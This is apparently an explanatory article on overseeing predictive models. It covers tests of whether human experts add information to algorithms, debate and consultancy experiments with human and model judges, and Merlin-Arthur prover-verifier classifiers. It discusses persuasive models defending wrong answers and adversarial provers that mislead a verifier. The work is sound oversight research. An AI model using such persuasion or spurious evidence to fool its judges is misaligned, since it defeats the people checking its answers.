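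Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, usually because the doctors had admitted both patients. If swaps were equally likely to add or remove errors, a split of 42 to 2 would almost never occur, so the test rejected the null hypothesis (*p* < 0.001). The doctors were using information that the nine items lacked. They might have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score ignores.

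Rejection means the expert's judgment could, at least in principle, improve the predictions of any algorithm limited to the same data. It doesn't mean the expert is more accurate or should have the power to override the algorithm. In this case, following the doctors whenever they disagreed with the score-above-7 rule would have lowered accuracy from 79% to 55%. Their judgment might be better used as another input to the algorithm.

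Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weaker evidence than rejecting it. With the 100 closest pairs, only six were informative and they split five to one, giving a *p*-value of 0.061, even though these were the same doctors. An expert who gives every case the same answer can't pass either, because swapping identical judgments changes nothing. Alur and colleagues warn against treating a failure to reject as a recommendation to automate.

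The test also needs true outcomes, and it assumes the expert's decision doesn't affect them. That is doubtful here, because an admitted patient is more likely to receive treatment in hospital, and that treatment counts as a bad outcome. Having a different specialist decide on treatment reduces this problem, as does counting patients who returned after discharge. The test is hard to use on images, since no two are alike. A researcher can instead pair images that a classifier gives the same probability, but rejection then shows only that the expert adds information to that particular classifier.

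A follow-up by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, gives a method for finding groups of cases that algorithms cannot distinguish but experts can. In an X-ray task, human judgment improved predictions for a group containing nearly 30% of patients. The method identifies such a group in advance, so a hospital could ask for human judgment on those patients and rely on the algorithm for the rest.

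### Judges who hear both sides

Another approach gives people arguments for and against an answer. In debate, two models defend different answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model defends an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can question it.

The experiments below all used questions with known answers and two options. They differ in what the judges lacked.

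| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Without help | One adviser | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The text | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | The text | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Recchia and colleagues, people | Expertise | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues, people in consultancy | Expertise | 51% | 49% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, people in debate | Expertise | 41% | – | 58% |

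*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging, but the judges could have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them, and the verified quotations supplied some of the text they were missing. The same method may not help a radiologist who can't see a tumour, because the radiologist already has the whole scan.

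In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the participants lacked expertise, and the adviser was right 75% of the time instead of half the time. Arguments for both answers helped participants on the questions the model got wrong, but the overall gain over a chatbot alone was not significant, and neither group beat the model.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also removed the hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges who had no expertise in them. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while consultancy had no significant effect.

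The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The debate group happened to start below 50% accuracy, so its gain is smaller than it looks, because random guessing would also have improved its score. The percentages match a rise from 38 to 53 right answers out of 92, and 53 is not significantly better than guessing. Only about a quarter of the judges were at least 85% confident after hearing arguments, and they were right 75% of the time. Weighted votes among judges reached 65% accuracy.

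Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues note that earlier studies without hidden information also had mixed results, and that one found debate useful only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to mark answers for training, cites an experiment with four oversight games in which every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

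Even a judge as good as those in the story experiment might not improve on a very accurate classifier. Suppose the judge accepts 88% of right answers and rejects 88% of wrong ones. If the classifier is right on 95 of 100 items, the judge rejects about four of its five wrong answers and about 11 of its 95 right ones. Only about 28% of these rejections are justified, so overriding the classifier on all of them would lower accuracy.

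### Classifiers that have to show their evidence

Prover-verifier methods require a strong program to convince a weaker one, usually with evidence that the weaker one can check. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) applies this idea to classification with three programs. Arthur, the verifier, sees only a small part of each input and either names a category or answers "don't know". Merlin selects parts that lead Arthur to the right category, and Morgana selects parts that lead it to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them made the selection.

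Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selections. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make him name a wrong category. If both are high, the parts Merlin selects should be real evidence for the category. Suppose Merlin always pointed to a hospital's text marker to indicate pneumonia. Morgana could point to the same marker on healthy patients' X-rays. Arthur would then have to either accept the marker and wrongly diagnose those patients, or reject it and miss the pneumonia cases Merlin shows him.

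*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) restates the guarantee for two categories. If Arthur and Morgana play as well as possible against Merlin, and both kinds of failure are rare, then Merlin's selections determine the category on almost all inputs. With real programs, the guarantee also depends on how good Morgana is at finding misleading parts compared with Merlin, so high soundness proves little if Morgana is bad at it.

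It also depends on how misleading parts are distributed, a property called asymmetric feature correlation. For example, 100 tumour scans might each contain a different mark, while one of 100 healthy scans contains all 100 marks. Morgana can fool Arthur on only that healthy scan, so soundness on healthy scans is 99%. But each mark appears in one tumour scan and one healthy scan, so it is not evidence of a tumour.

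Researchers need labelled data to measure completeness and soundness. If sarcasm is labelled as praise, Merlin can pass by selecting phrases that reliably predict the wrong label. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so a doctor looking at one selected patch of a scan can't be sure the answer is right.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes such averages from guarantees that limit how often false claims are accepted, whatever the prover does. It describes Self-Proving Models, which offer such a guarantee. A fixed procedure checks a proof of each answer, and a wrong answer is unlikely to pass whatever the model presents as proof. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) instead develops proofs about a model's overall statistical performance. To verify single answers, someone has to specify in advance what counts as a proof. This is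 easy for the claim that 391 is 17 × 23, which anyone can check by multiplying, but nobody has an equivalent procedure for deciding whether a film review is sarcastic.
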